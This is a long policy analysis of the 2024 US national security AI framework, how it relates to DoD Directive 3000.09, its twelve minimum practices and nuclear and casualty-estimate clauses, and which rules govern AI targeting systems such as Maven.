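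The list also included malicious software designed to let AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risked unintended operation, autonomous spread, or physical damage to critical infrastructure.

The framework's most explicit reference to physical attack came from M-24-10, whose first appendix lists "applying kinetic force" among the activities presumed to affect safety. The framework adopted that appendix only for activities that took place in the United States, affected US persons, or related to immigration. AI that significantly influenced a strike in Yemen was therefore presumed to be high-impact under this entry if the target was an American citizen, but not if the target was a Yemeni citizen. The general test could still have covered AI used in a strike on a Yemeni citizen, unless the AI was part of a weapon system, because the framework left weapon systems to the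 directive.

### The clause on collateral damage

The framework's most specific rule on strikes was in its list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to determine "collateral damage and casualty estimations" before kinetic action unless trained personnel provided oversight and the system had undergone rigorous testing and assurance.

The clause included "identifying the presence of noncombatants", so it covered a program that looks for people in drone video as well as one that predicts how far a blast will reach. It did not cover damage assessments after a strike or, if "kinetic" has its usual meaning of physical force, forecasts of harm from a cyberattack.

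The framework is less clear about when AI "determines" an estimate. A program plainly does so if an analyst copies its figure into the strike plan. It is arguable whether a program does so if the analyst makes an estimate by established methods and then uses the program to look for people the analyst missed. The reference to identifying noncombatants favors including this second use, because finding the people is part of the estimate.

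The first condition required testing "within the AI systems' well-defined uses" and across their entire lifecycles. A tool tested on isolated desert compounds would have needed more testing before anyone used it on apartment blocks, and testing would have had to continue after the tool entered service. But the clause set no maximum error rate, so a tool that failed to detect one civilian in ten might have passed or failed depending on what the agency considered rigorous. The clause also did not require a tester from outside the program.

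The second condition required the people overseeing the AI to be trained, to be responsible for the estimates, and to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It did not specify whether they had to check every estimate, see the underlying video, or have time to make their own estimates.

That phrase resembles the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the wording comes from the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. The clause omitted "human", which makes little difference because it already referred to trained personnel. Omitting "over the use of force" matters more, because the required judgment concerned an estimate, and the people exercising it might have had no say in whether to attack. For example, an officer could have satisfied the clause by carefully checking a forecast of four civilian deaths, and the commander would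 then have decided under other rules whether four deaths were excessive.

NSM-25 warned that operators who did not understand the limits of AI systems, including those used in conflicts, might be less able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. It mentioned this as a risk for agencies to manage and did not make such judgment a standard for each decision to use force.

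The introduction to the prohibited list barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the listed things. This wording suits a ban on persecuting people because of their religion, but it is awkward for a rule about inadequate testing. Read very literally, the rule might have covered only an agency that meant to skip the tests, not one that tested carelessly. The better reading is that the purpose in question was to estimate harm, and that both conditions applied whenever an agency had this purpose, since otherwise they would have had almost no effect.

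The clause was stronger on the prohibited list than a similar entry would have been on the high-impact list, because no official could waive its conditions. The minimum practices probably also applied in many cases. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so an AI forecast of that harm could easily be a principal basis for approving a strike.

### The nuclear clause

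The last entry on the list of prohibited uses barred agencies from letting AI replace the human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The clause required a person to remain involved in the critical steps before and after the president's decision, including those needed to end a nuclear attack. Officers may have to tell the president beforehand whether radar and satellites have detected an attack, and others have to carry out the order afterward. The clause did not ban AI from either stage, so software could have sorted sensor data or drafted options for the president as long as it did not replace the human. The clause did not define "critical" or specify how closely the person had to check the software's work.

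Breaking Defense said the rule reaffirmed longstanding American policy. Liang, citing Bloomberg, reports that Biden and President Xi Jinping of China renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, three weeks after the framework's release.

### The twelve minimum practices

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for both new and existing high-impact AI. In order, the framework required them to:

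1. Assess the AI's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. The assessment should show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use it.
2. Test the system in a realistic context. An agency that could not confirm that the system worked and that its risks were under control should not use it.
3. Obtain an evaluation, where practicable, from a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system.
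4. Identify and reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
5. Reduce overreliance on the AI, through training and other measures.
6. Train and assess operators, who had to know the system's limitations and how it was likely to fail.
7. Ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI.
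8. Give staff a protected way to report unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses.
9. Monitor and test the AI regularly, and share the results with its operators.
10. Have people periodically review whether the context, risks, benefits or need for the AI had changed.
11. Mitigate new risks as they emerged.
12. Send especially risky uses to senior leaders for approval, including uses that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy.

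The first two practices came closest to a veto because each described circumstances in which an agency should give up a system. The third provided for a somewhat independent review, but the reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer. The directive's senior review is a stronger check because its three officials come from outside the service seeking the weapon.

The fifth practice addressed automation bias, which M-24-10 defines as a tendency to favor a machine's suggestions too much and to ignore or fail to look for contradictory information from other sources. For example, an operator who has seen a program identify forty tanks correctly may barely check the next identification, even if the program has mistaken a tractor for a tank. The framework required agencies to have processes to counter this bias but set no method or target. An agency could have tested whether operators caught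 deliberately inserted errors, or only shown staff a slide presentation once a year.

### What "human consideration and/or oversight" left open

The seventh practice was the framework's general rule on the human role. It required agencies to establish clear human accountability for AI-based decisions and actions, and to maintain a process for referring difficult cases to senior leaders. For example, if a program recommended adding a man to a list of suspected terrorists, a person had to be accountable for the listing, and an analyst with doubts needed a way to refer the case to senior leaders.

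The framework joined "consideration" and "oversight" with "and/or", so an agency could choose one and omit the other. "Consideration" suggests that a person thinks about a particular output before acting on it, while "oversight" could mean supervising the system as a whole, for instance by reviewing a sample of its results each month. Under the second reading, an agency could arguably have let the software add names to a watch list automatically, as long as a supervisor audited the list and was accountable for it.

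The practice also did not state whether a person had to intervene before the AI's output took effect, how long a review should take, what information the reviewer needed, or whether the reviewer had to be able to overrule the AI. An officer who approved fifty recommendations in ten minutes might have counted as considering them. An inspector could have objected under the training and overreliance rules, but would have had little basis for objecting from the words "appropriate human consideration" alone.

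Some of this flexibility made sense because the same practice had to apply to identifying suspects, handling nuclear materials and running network-defense software, where waiting for a person might let an attack succeed. But elsewhere the framework had more specific rules for high-stakes uses, requiring a human in the loop for critical nuclear steps and trained, responsible staff for casualty estimates. It had no comparable rule for deciding that a person was a threat, although that decision can also lead to the person's death.

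### Did the Pentagon carry out the practices?

On 29 October 2024, five days after the framework's release, officials from across the Defense Department met to divide up the work. John Turner was an acting deputy in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Department's AI policy. He counted 66 actions in NSM-25, its classified annex and the framework, according to DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024). Turner also said that the Department would revisit Directive 3000.09 to make sure it complied. He later wrote that the directive's approval processes were "well positioned to incorporate" the minimum practices. The Department did not reissue the directive while the framework was in force.

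Later that year, the CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported that the office was developing Department-wide guidance for implementing the minimum practices in both M-24-10 and NSM-25, and for certifying compliance with them. The office was also building an initial list of AI uses for an internal inventory. The statement said the office had issued no waivers of the M-24-10 practices and did not currently plan to, but this did not cover the framework's practices.

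The Pentagon was already behind with its own AI rules. The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance work found that a directive setting out the office's powers, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later, as was the accompanying instruction on AI policy. Officials told the evaluators that the missing policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The office was supposed to get the whole Department to follow the framework. It had also produced a toolkit for checking AI projects against the ethical principles, but its use was voluntary.

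There seems to be no public evidence that the Pentagon applied the minimum practices to any particular system in the thirteen months between the April 2025 deadline and the framework's rescission. The framework and NSM-25 required several documents that could show whether it did. The Department's guidance was due by the same April deadline and was to be public where feasible. A detailed report to the president on the work done was due by 21 July 2025. The Secretary also had to publish an unclassified count of waivers each year. None of these appears to be public.

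The inventory of high-impact uses went to the president's national security adviser, and agencies did not have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon ignored the practices or followed them in secret. The lack of public records is weak evidence that it ignored them, because the system was designed to keep most records internal. The missing waiver count is stronger evidence, because the framework required its publication and a bare number would have revealed very little about any weapon or operation.

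Other evidence suggests that careful testing was losing support. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. That year, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, removed its responsible AI guidelines from its website. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that ordered the CDAO to enforce data-sharing rules to "further unlock our data for AI exploitation and mission advantage". These changes would have made the practices harder to carry out, but they don't prove that anyone stopped trying.

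Congress also ordered the Pentagon to build something similar. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires a standardized framework for assessing the AI models the Department already uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for setting up the assessment team and June 2027 for the framework. Lawmakers apparently did not think the Department had a uniform process when they passed the law, about eight months after the 2024 framework's own deadline. In March 2026, Toh and Ayoub wrote that the Trump administration was still considering how to update NSM-25, so officials may have been reluctant to put work into rules they expected to change.

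### Criticism from both directions

Before the framework appeared, civil-liberties groups asked the administration to use M-24-10 as the baseline and to ensure that Congress and the public understood how agencies were applying AI to national security. They made these requests in a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024). The administration met much of the first request but much less of the second. NSM-25 ordered the framework to be as consistent with M-24-10 as feasible, and both tests for high-impact AI closely follow the budget office's wording.

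When the framework came out, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that it would let agencies "police themselves", as Newsday reported. Toh and Ayoub make the same objection in more detail. Agencies did not have to report their compliance to Congress or to an outside body such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the rules offered no remedy to people harmed by AI. The framework required internal oversight officials to report at least once a year and to release those reports as far as secrecy allowed. But each agency would have decided what to withhold from its own reports, so it could have withheld evidence of its failures.

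The administration's main reply was that clear rules would speed up the adoption of AI. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan argued that "uncertainty breeds caution", according to Liang, meaning that officials who don't know what is allowed will hesitate to use new tools. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum balanced clear prohibitions against rapid adoption and built on decades of experience with testing AI. These are reasonable arguments for having rules, but they don't answer the ACLU's complaint. Experienced testers can still face pressure to approve a system their commanders want, which is when an outside check is most useful.

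Others worried that the rules would restrict the military too much. A contributor to the R Street Institute's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions, warned that China and other competitors would not respect American limits, and wanted regular reviews of the prohibited and high-impact categories so that they did not unduly limit national security uses. The framework provided for periodic review, and it is hard to name an existing military use that it ended. Its rule on casualty estimates was conditional, and its nuclear rule matched existing policy. Delay is a stronger objection, since following twelve practices for each high-impact use could take a great deal of staff time, but no published figures show how much it took.

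After President Trump rescinded the framework, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, regretted the loss of the framework's "concrete steps". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that NSPM-11 offered no similar framework for protecting fundamental rights.

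## What did the framework leave to the directive?

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* addressed AI in weapons in one sentence: uses of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems "are covered by the policies articulated in" Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies."

The sentence deferring to the directive stood alone between the list of seven presumed high-impact activities and the heading on AI that affects federal personnel. It did not state whether the framework's rules still applied to weapons. A company building a munition with AI in its seeker might therefore have had to satisfy either the directive alone or both the directive and the framework's twelve minimum practices.

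### Did weapons AI leave the framework altogether?

On the simplest reading, the framework left weapons AI to the directive and imposed no rules of its own. The word "covered" supports this reading, because the framework defines its own scope with the same verb: it "covers AI when it is being used as a component of" a national security system. If the two documents covered separate fields, weapons belonged to the directive. This reading also gives the sentence about the directive a purpose. The directive already bound the Pentagon, so merely repeating that it applied would have added little.

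But other passages suggest that weapons AI did not leave the framework entirely. Footnote 4 lists the activities that the framework "does not govern", and weapons are not among them, though this was the obvious place to exclude them. The scope section also provides that either the framework or M-24-10, the budget office's memorandum, must govern "all AI use by federal agencies". If the framework did not cover weapons AI, M-24-10 would have to, which would make little sense for weapons such as missiles.

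The framework's declared scope also included weapons. The law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that a national security system includes "equipment integral to weapons or weapons systems".

Exempting autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from the entire framework would also have had strange results. The framework banned removing a human from critical steps in a president's nuclear decision, but the directive has no nuclear clause. With the exemption, the ban would not have applied to AI built into an autonomous or semi-autonomous nuclear weapon system, where it could matter a great deal. Similarly, the ban on inferring a person's ethnicity solely from biometrics would not have applied to a munition that did so to select human targets. The drafters probably intended neither result.

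### Did both sets of rules apply in full?

The opposite reading is that a weapon had to satisfy both the directive and the whole framework. The best support for this reading is the memorandum NSM-25, which ordered that high-impact activities "shall include" any AI that met its "principal basis" test and made no exception for weapons. Software that picks out a tank for a munition to attack easily meets that test. The framework ranked below the memorandum, so it could not simply cancel the order.

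On the evening before the framework's release, a reporter asked about the safety of AI targeting and whether the administration would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), a senior official replied that the framework "outlines the requirement for adherence to" the directive and also listed prohibited and high-impact uses "that are relevant."

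The official seemed to say that the two sets of rules apply together. But the reporter had asked about two things, and the official may have meant that the directive covers autonomous weapons and the high-impact list covers AI targeting.

The Pentagon's first reaction is somewhat better evidence that the minimum practices had something to do with weapons. John Turner of the Pentagon's AI office expected the directive's approval processes to incorporate the practices, and there would have been little to incorporate if they were unrelated to weapons. However, Turner may only have wanted the two sets of rules to match.

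The directive leaves room for additional rules. It describes its senior approvals as "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies and issuances". Six months before the framework appeared, Jack Shanahan (2024) stressed those words in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, in answer to critics who thought that AI weapons bypassed the normal safeguards. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that brought AI to intelligence analysis. The directive's wording means that a weapon that passes the senior review must still follow other rules. However, it refers only to "applicable" policies, and it doesn't establish whether the framework was one of them.

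The main difficulty is that the deference sentence does not state that one set of rules adds to another. Elsewhere, the framework stated this explicitly when that was the intent. The safeguards for federal personnel applied "in addition to those practices required for high-impact AI", and military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration.

### Did the split follow function?

A third possibility is that the two documents divided AI by what it did. The framework applied to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", not to whole information systems. Both documents could therefore apply to the same strike operation, the framework to the software that forecast civilian casualties and the directive to the software that steered the missile.

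Breaking Defense reported in October 2024 that the framework "largely defers" to the directive on autonomous weapons, and that the new policies focused instead on AI that analyzes information and makes decisions, including decisions about lethal force.

Shanahan had proposed a similar boundary that April, sorting military AI first into weapon systems and decision support systems, and then into five levels of risk. A generative AI model that plans attack options would be a "critical decision support system". It would need thorough testing, but commanders might tolerate more risk from it than from a weapon. Shanahan wanted one risk scale for both kinds of system, but the administration ended up with two documents that measured risk differently.

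The functionality clause supports this reading less than it first appears to, because its purpose was to separate AI from the ordinary software around it, not weapons from analysts' tools. The deference sentence does distinguish weapons from analysts' tools, but it does so by where the AI is *used*.

If the Army trained one model to recognize trucks and installed it on an analyst's workstation and in a munition's seeker, only the copy in the munition would be AI used in a weapon system, even though both copies do the same job. The sentence's literal wording also covers a program that predicts engine faults on a semi-autonomous armed drone, although that program has no role in choosing targets.

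### A narrower division

The text best supports a modified version of the third reading, in which the division depended on where the AI was used and affected only the high-impact tier. For AI inside an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, the directive replaced the framework's test for high-impact uses and the minimum practices that came with it. The framework's prohibitions still applied to that AI, as did its general commitments on the law of war. AI outside the weapon remained fully under the framework.

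This reading explains why the sentence appears at the end of the high-impact section rather than in the scope section or footnote 4. It also gives the sentence a practical effect and keeps the nuclear ban intact. NSM-25 has no weapons exception, which still counts against this reading. But the memorandum let officials "retain their existing authorities and responsibilities", which could justify leaving the review of weapons to the people who already did it. The argument for applying both sets of rules in full is nearly as strong.

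When the framework came out, outside experts did not resolve whether the prohibitions still applied to a weapon. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reported only that the framework "defers" to the directive on these weapons. Covington summarized the high-impact list without mentioning the sentence that followed it. The Pentagon's own guidance could have answered the question, but neither it nor any other official interpretation from 2025 appears to be public.

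Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center complained in Just Security that civil society could hardly assess the guardrails without knowing "which guardrails are supposed to apply to a particular program." Patel was writing about the boundary between the framework and M-24-10, but the complaint applies equally to the boundary between the framework and the directive.

Keeping the prohibitions in force for weapons creates its own problem. An autonomous munition's software might look for bystanders before the final dive and break off the attack if it finds any. The framework's clause on casualty estimates included "identifying the presence of noncombatants" and required trained, responsible people to oversee that work. But nobody can oversee the check in flight if the munition has lost contact with its operator.

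Read strictly, the clause would have banned a feature that protects civilians while allowing a munition that did not check for them at all. A more sensible reading is that people could exercise the oversight in advance, by testing the software and setting the conditions under which it breaks off an attack. But the framework did not say so, and a cautious program lawyer might have advised leaving the feature out.

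### "Successor or related policies"

The word "successor" made the framework's reference to Directive 3000.09 a dynamic reference, the legal term for one that applies to whichever version is in force at the time. The reference would therefore not become obsolete if the Department replaced the 2023 text.

"Related" is vaguer, and the framework did not define it. The senior official on the White House call spoke of policies "that address autonomous or semiautonomous weapons systems", which seems a reasonable limit. The most likely candidates are documents cited in the directive, such as the Department of Defense's rules on legal reviews and non-lethal weapons and its responsible AI strategy. The directive reprints the department's five AI ethical principles but only cites the strategy, so officials could arguably have changed what a weapons program had to do by rewriting the strategy, without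 amending the directive or the framework.

The Pentagon controlled the directive alone, while any update to the framework had to go through the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, where the State Department and the intelligence community also take part. Because the framework referred to the directive, the content of the White House's rule on weapons changed whenever the Pentagon changed the directive.

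If the Pentagon had exempted all loitering munitions from the senior review in 2025, the framework would immediately have referred to a weaker rule, with no change to its own wording. No other department would have had a vote on the exemption, although every member of the committee would have had a say in even a small change to the clause on casualty estimates. A stricter directive would have applied under the framework just as automatically.

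Many people welcomed this kind of flexibility. In Just Security, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, praised the "much easier interagency process" for updating the framework because it would let policies evolve with the technology. CSIS cited this ease of amendment as one reason for separating the framework from the memorandum. The deference sentence allowed even more flexibility, since the rules on weapons could change without any interagency process.

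A good argument for that arrangement is that the Pentagon knows its weapons best and may have to react quickly to a new threat. The directive was already flexible, though, which weakens that argument. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 included updating the directive, said the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

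Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, urged the administration in Just Security to generally have several agencies review high-impact operations. The National Security Council would lead the process, which would resemble those that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. For weapons, the deference sentence instead left both the rules and the reviews with the Department of Defense.

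Some limits on the Pentagon remained. The president could order it to restore a rule, and the Deputies Committee could amend the deference sentence. If the prohibitions still applied to weapons, the Pentagon could not escape them by rewriting the directive. NSM-25 also required each department to send its AI guidance to the national security adviser before issuing it, but a new version of the directive probably would not have counted as such guidance.

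The reference to successors never took effect because the Pentagon did not reissue the directive before the White House rescinded the framework.

### Which safeguards were stricter?

The table compares the framework's rules for high-impact AI with the directive's rules for weapons. Entries that mention the senior review apply only to the autonomous weapons that need it. Unless noted otherwise, the directive's other entries apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

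| Safeguard | Framework | Directive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks, data and alternatives for every high-impact use | Senior review before development and again before fielding; ordinary acquisition process for exempt weapons | Directive for weapons under senior review; framework for the rest |
| Realistic testing | "Sufficiently in a realistic context", or no use | Rigorous tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behavior | Directive |
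| Independent evaluation | Where practicable, by someone not directly involved in development | Three senior officials in the senior review; the Pentagon's operational test office for weapons under its oversight | Directive, where these checks apply |
| Bias | Look for harmful bias, including gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, and reduce it | A general principle of minimizing "unintended bias" | Framework |
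| Overreliance | Processes to counter automation bias | No mention by name; clear interfaces and training on the system's limits | Framework |
| Operator training | Training on the specific use and its likely failures, plus an assessment of operators | Training in capabilities, doctrine and tactics, with certification by service and agency heads | About equal |
| Ability to stop the system | No specific requirement | Procedures for switching functions off; AI that people can disengage or deactivate | Directive |
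| Legal review | General duty to obey the law | A review of each weapon's purchase or modification | Directive |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and human reviews, with test results for operators | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests; checks that updates have not weakened safety features | Framework on continuing need; directive on technical changes |
| Inventory | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None; only a record of why a weapon is exempt from the senior review | Framework |
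| Who may waive | Chief AI Officer, for any minimum practice, for up to a year at a time | Deputy Secretary, for the senior review only, with no time limit | Directive on rank and scope; framework on time limits and reporting |
| What the public sees | Yearly number of waivers, added categories of restricted uses, and oversight reports as far as secrecy allows | No required publication about individual weapons, reviews or waivers | Framework |

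The directive was generally stricter than the framework about engineering. Section 3 requires testers to verify that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data. It leaves the detailed methods to other guidance, so NOTUS was only partly right when it reported in 2026 that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The framework was no more specific about methods, and it required less of the tests. An agency could have met the framework's standard without trying to deceive the software, but a weapon has to work against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming.

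The framework was stricter than the directive about the people affected by AI and about record-keeping. For example, pedestrian-detection software might work well for adults but often miss children. If an agency had used it in a high-impact targeting tool, the framework would have required the agency to look for such differences between groups. The directive requires a weapons program using the same software to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but that principle does not specifically require comparing error rates by age. The program's general tests might reveal the problem, but only if the test data included enough children.

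The framework also called for an assessment of whether AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives, but the directive doesn't require a weapons program to show that it is. The three senior officials who verify that a weapon is safe and controllable enough don't have to consider whether an older missile without AI would do the job as well with less risk to civilians.

Each document was stricter about waivers in some respects. Under the framework, a Chief AI Officer could waive even the practice on testing if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the waiver in writing, could not delegate the decision, and had to inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency, but cannot waive testing or legal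 reviews. However, the directive does not require written reasons or set an expiry date, so a weapon that skipped the senior review could remain in service long after the emergency had ended.

If the narrower reading is correct, the division mattered most for weapons exempt from the senior review. A semi-autonomous missile with AI in its seeker still needs realistic tests and a legal review. The minimum practices would have added an assessment of risks and alternatives and, where practicable, an independent evaluation. The framework's separate inventory rule would have required an entry in the yearly list of high-impact uses. The deference sentence removed those duties. The directive partly makes up for the missing independent evaluation, because the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates whether weapons under its oversight, including semi-autonomous ones, have met testing standards.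 But the directive doesn't require a comparison with alternatives or an inventory.

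## Which rules covered AI that proposes targets but does not fire?

The framework left AI used in weapon systems to the directive, so it covered software that recommends targets from a command post, unless that software counted as part of a weapon. The Pentagon's best-known example of such software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began by using AI to analyze drone video. Maven gives commanders and their staffs a digital map of the battlefield and helps them decide what to attack and with what.

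### From raw data to an approved strike

Much about Maven is secret, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it as a model to describe such software in general.

Suppose an enemy has hidden a rocket launcher in an orchard. The software takes in images, sensor and intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather data, and sometimes social media or military chat. It links a radar track, a satellite photograph and an intercepted message that seem to concern the same launcher, and marks it on the map. It then ranks the launcher against other threats for the officer who directs the artillery, and suggests which friendly units could best attack it. Once the officer approves, the software can format the order and send it to the chosen unit.

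The Pentagon relies on the officer's approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported that as the military collected more data, it needed more people to review and approve potential targets. Its report drew on remarks by retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran.

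### Maven's growth and its use of language models

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, the system was central to the corps's targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using it could do work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Communications and intelligence also improved over those nearly twenty years, so AI probably does not account for the entire difference.

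In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command had licenses. That March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. One of the models was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 to integrate Claude into its systems, but CBS News reported in March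 2026 that the Pentagon had canceled the contract after a dispute over who could restrict the model's use.

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, was the largest known test. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). NOTUS adds that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate those first 1,000 attacks.

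These figures do not show how many of the targets AI was the first to propose. Planners may have chosen many of them before the war and used the software mainly to check, sort and assign them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that militaries have been bringing AI into targeting for nearly a decade, but that the scale and pace of the strikes seem new.

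Maven is one of several such systems. The Pentagon launched Thunderforge in March 2025 to bring AI into military planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool built on software agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Israel has used a program called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza.

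### What makes software part of a weapon?

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system covers functions that seem very similar to Maven's, such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator (drawing the operator's attention to them) and prioritizing selected ones. These functions count only when they belong to a weapon system.

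If an armed helicopter's targeting sight highlights six trucks and ranks them for the gunner, the directive applies to that feature. It does not apply if a workstation fifty kilometers away shows an officer the same six trucks in the same order, even though the officer may be less able than the gunner to see that one of the trucks is an ambulance.

In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) discusses three systems from a 2020 demonstration. TITAN, a ground station, combined data from many sources. Prometheus used that data to recognize threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the resulting targets with weapons. Together, they did most of the work from receiving the data to choosing the weapon.

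Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, concluded in December 2022 that none of the three was a weapon system and that the directive therefore governed none of them. The 2012 version of the directive, then in force, did not explicitly exclude systems that are not weapon systems. The January 2023 version does, which makes Meier's conclusion stronger today.

The directive takes the term "weapon system" from the Department's dictionary of military terms. Editions before 2023 define it, roughly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. "Equipment" and "services" are broad enough to include software, but the self-sufficiency condition probably excludes Maven. A rocket battery can take coordinates over the radio from a soldier with a paper map, so it does not need Maven to fight.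 Maven might count as part of a weapon system if the Army bought a launcher that accepted targets only from Maven.

If Maven were a weapon system, it would have to meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, interfaces, realistic testing, legal review and operator training, none of which apply to it now. It would still not need the senior review as long as an operator selected every target, because that would make it semi-autonomous.

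### Should the whole chain count as one weapon?

CSIS argues that the rules should cover AI that proposes targets but does not fire. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) calls the traditional view "weapon centered". On this view, destructive power lies in the hardware, and people decide when and how to use it. CSIS thinks this view is out of date because software increasingly combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and directs the drones.

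The think tank CSIS draws its main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, connected by software called Delta. CSIS considers software with that role to be the real fighting system, and each drone to be only the part that delivers the explosive.

CSIS also argues from the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which depends on whether something can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator, not on what it is made of. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any "agent" that can do this, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. It cites NSPM-11 in support, which treats AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable.

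The proposal would close a loophole. One program might pick a target, a second choose a launcher, and a third send the order to the launcher, which fires as soon as the order arrives. A lawyer who examined each part separately might conclude that none of the three programs is a weapon and that the launcher fires only on command. Together, however, the parts select and attack targets without an operator. The current directive may already cover such a combination, but it contains no instruction to assess the parts together.

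The argument is weaker for Maven as the Pentagon describes it. If an officer approves every target, Maven does not meet CSIS's proposed definition, because it cannot engage anything without further human intervention. CSIS describes Maven as built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones. It only predicts that such software will soon work without an operator in the loop.

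CSIS also claims that its definition would bring in any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This claim is much broader than the definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using AI to plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units. Artillery can't fire without shells, so an AI that plans deliveries could lead to a kill, but few people would want three senior officials to review it as a weapon.

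DiNapoli would have the Pentagon apply one standard, "meaningful human control", to AI throughout the development, selection and engagement of targets, instead of redefining weapons. Control would generally be meaningful if a person could understand the system and shape its outcomes. This would avoid having to decide where a weapon system ends. But the United States has repeatedly rejected international proposals for meaningful human control, and "shape" could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate".

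In June 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee took a third approach and proposed ordering the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that supports target development or recommends attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change," which suggests that the directive did not already cover such software.

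### How the framework reached targeting software

The framework could apply to software that was not a weapon. Maven fits the definition of a national security system because it supports intelligence and military command, so the framework covered any of its functions that relied on AI. The list of presumed high-impact activities did not include choosing targets, but three other provisions could apply.

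The first rule was the general "principal basis" test. A decision to bomb a target carries significant risks, so whether the test applied depended on how much the staff relied on the software.

The second was the entry on classifying people as terrorists or other security threats, which could apply when Maven helped find people. The third was the clause on estimates of civilian harm.

DiNapoli writes that a target-nomination system like the Gospel would have "no public-facing governance" in the Pentagon unless it was embedded in a weapon. That claim was too strong while the 2024 framework was in effect, because the framework was public and had provisions that could cover such a system. The claim is more accurate now that the White House has rescinded the framework.

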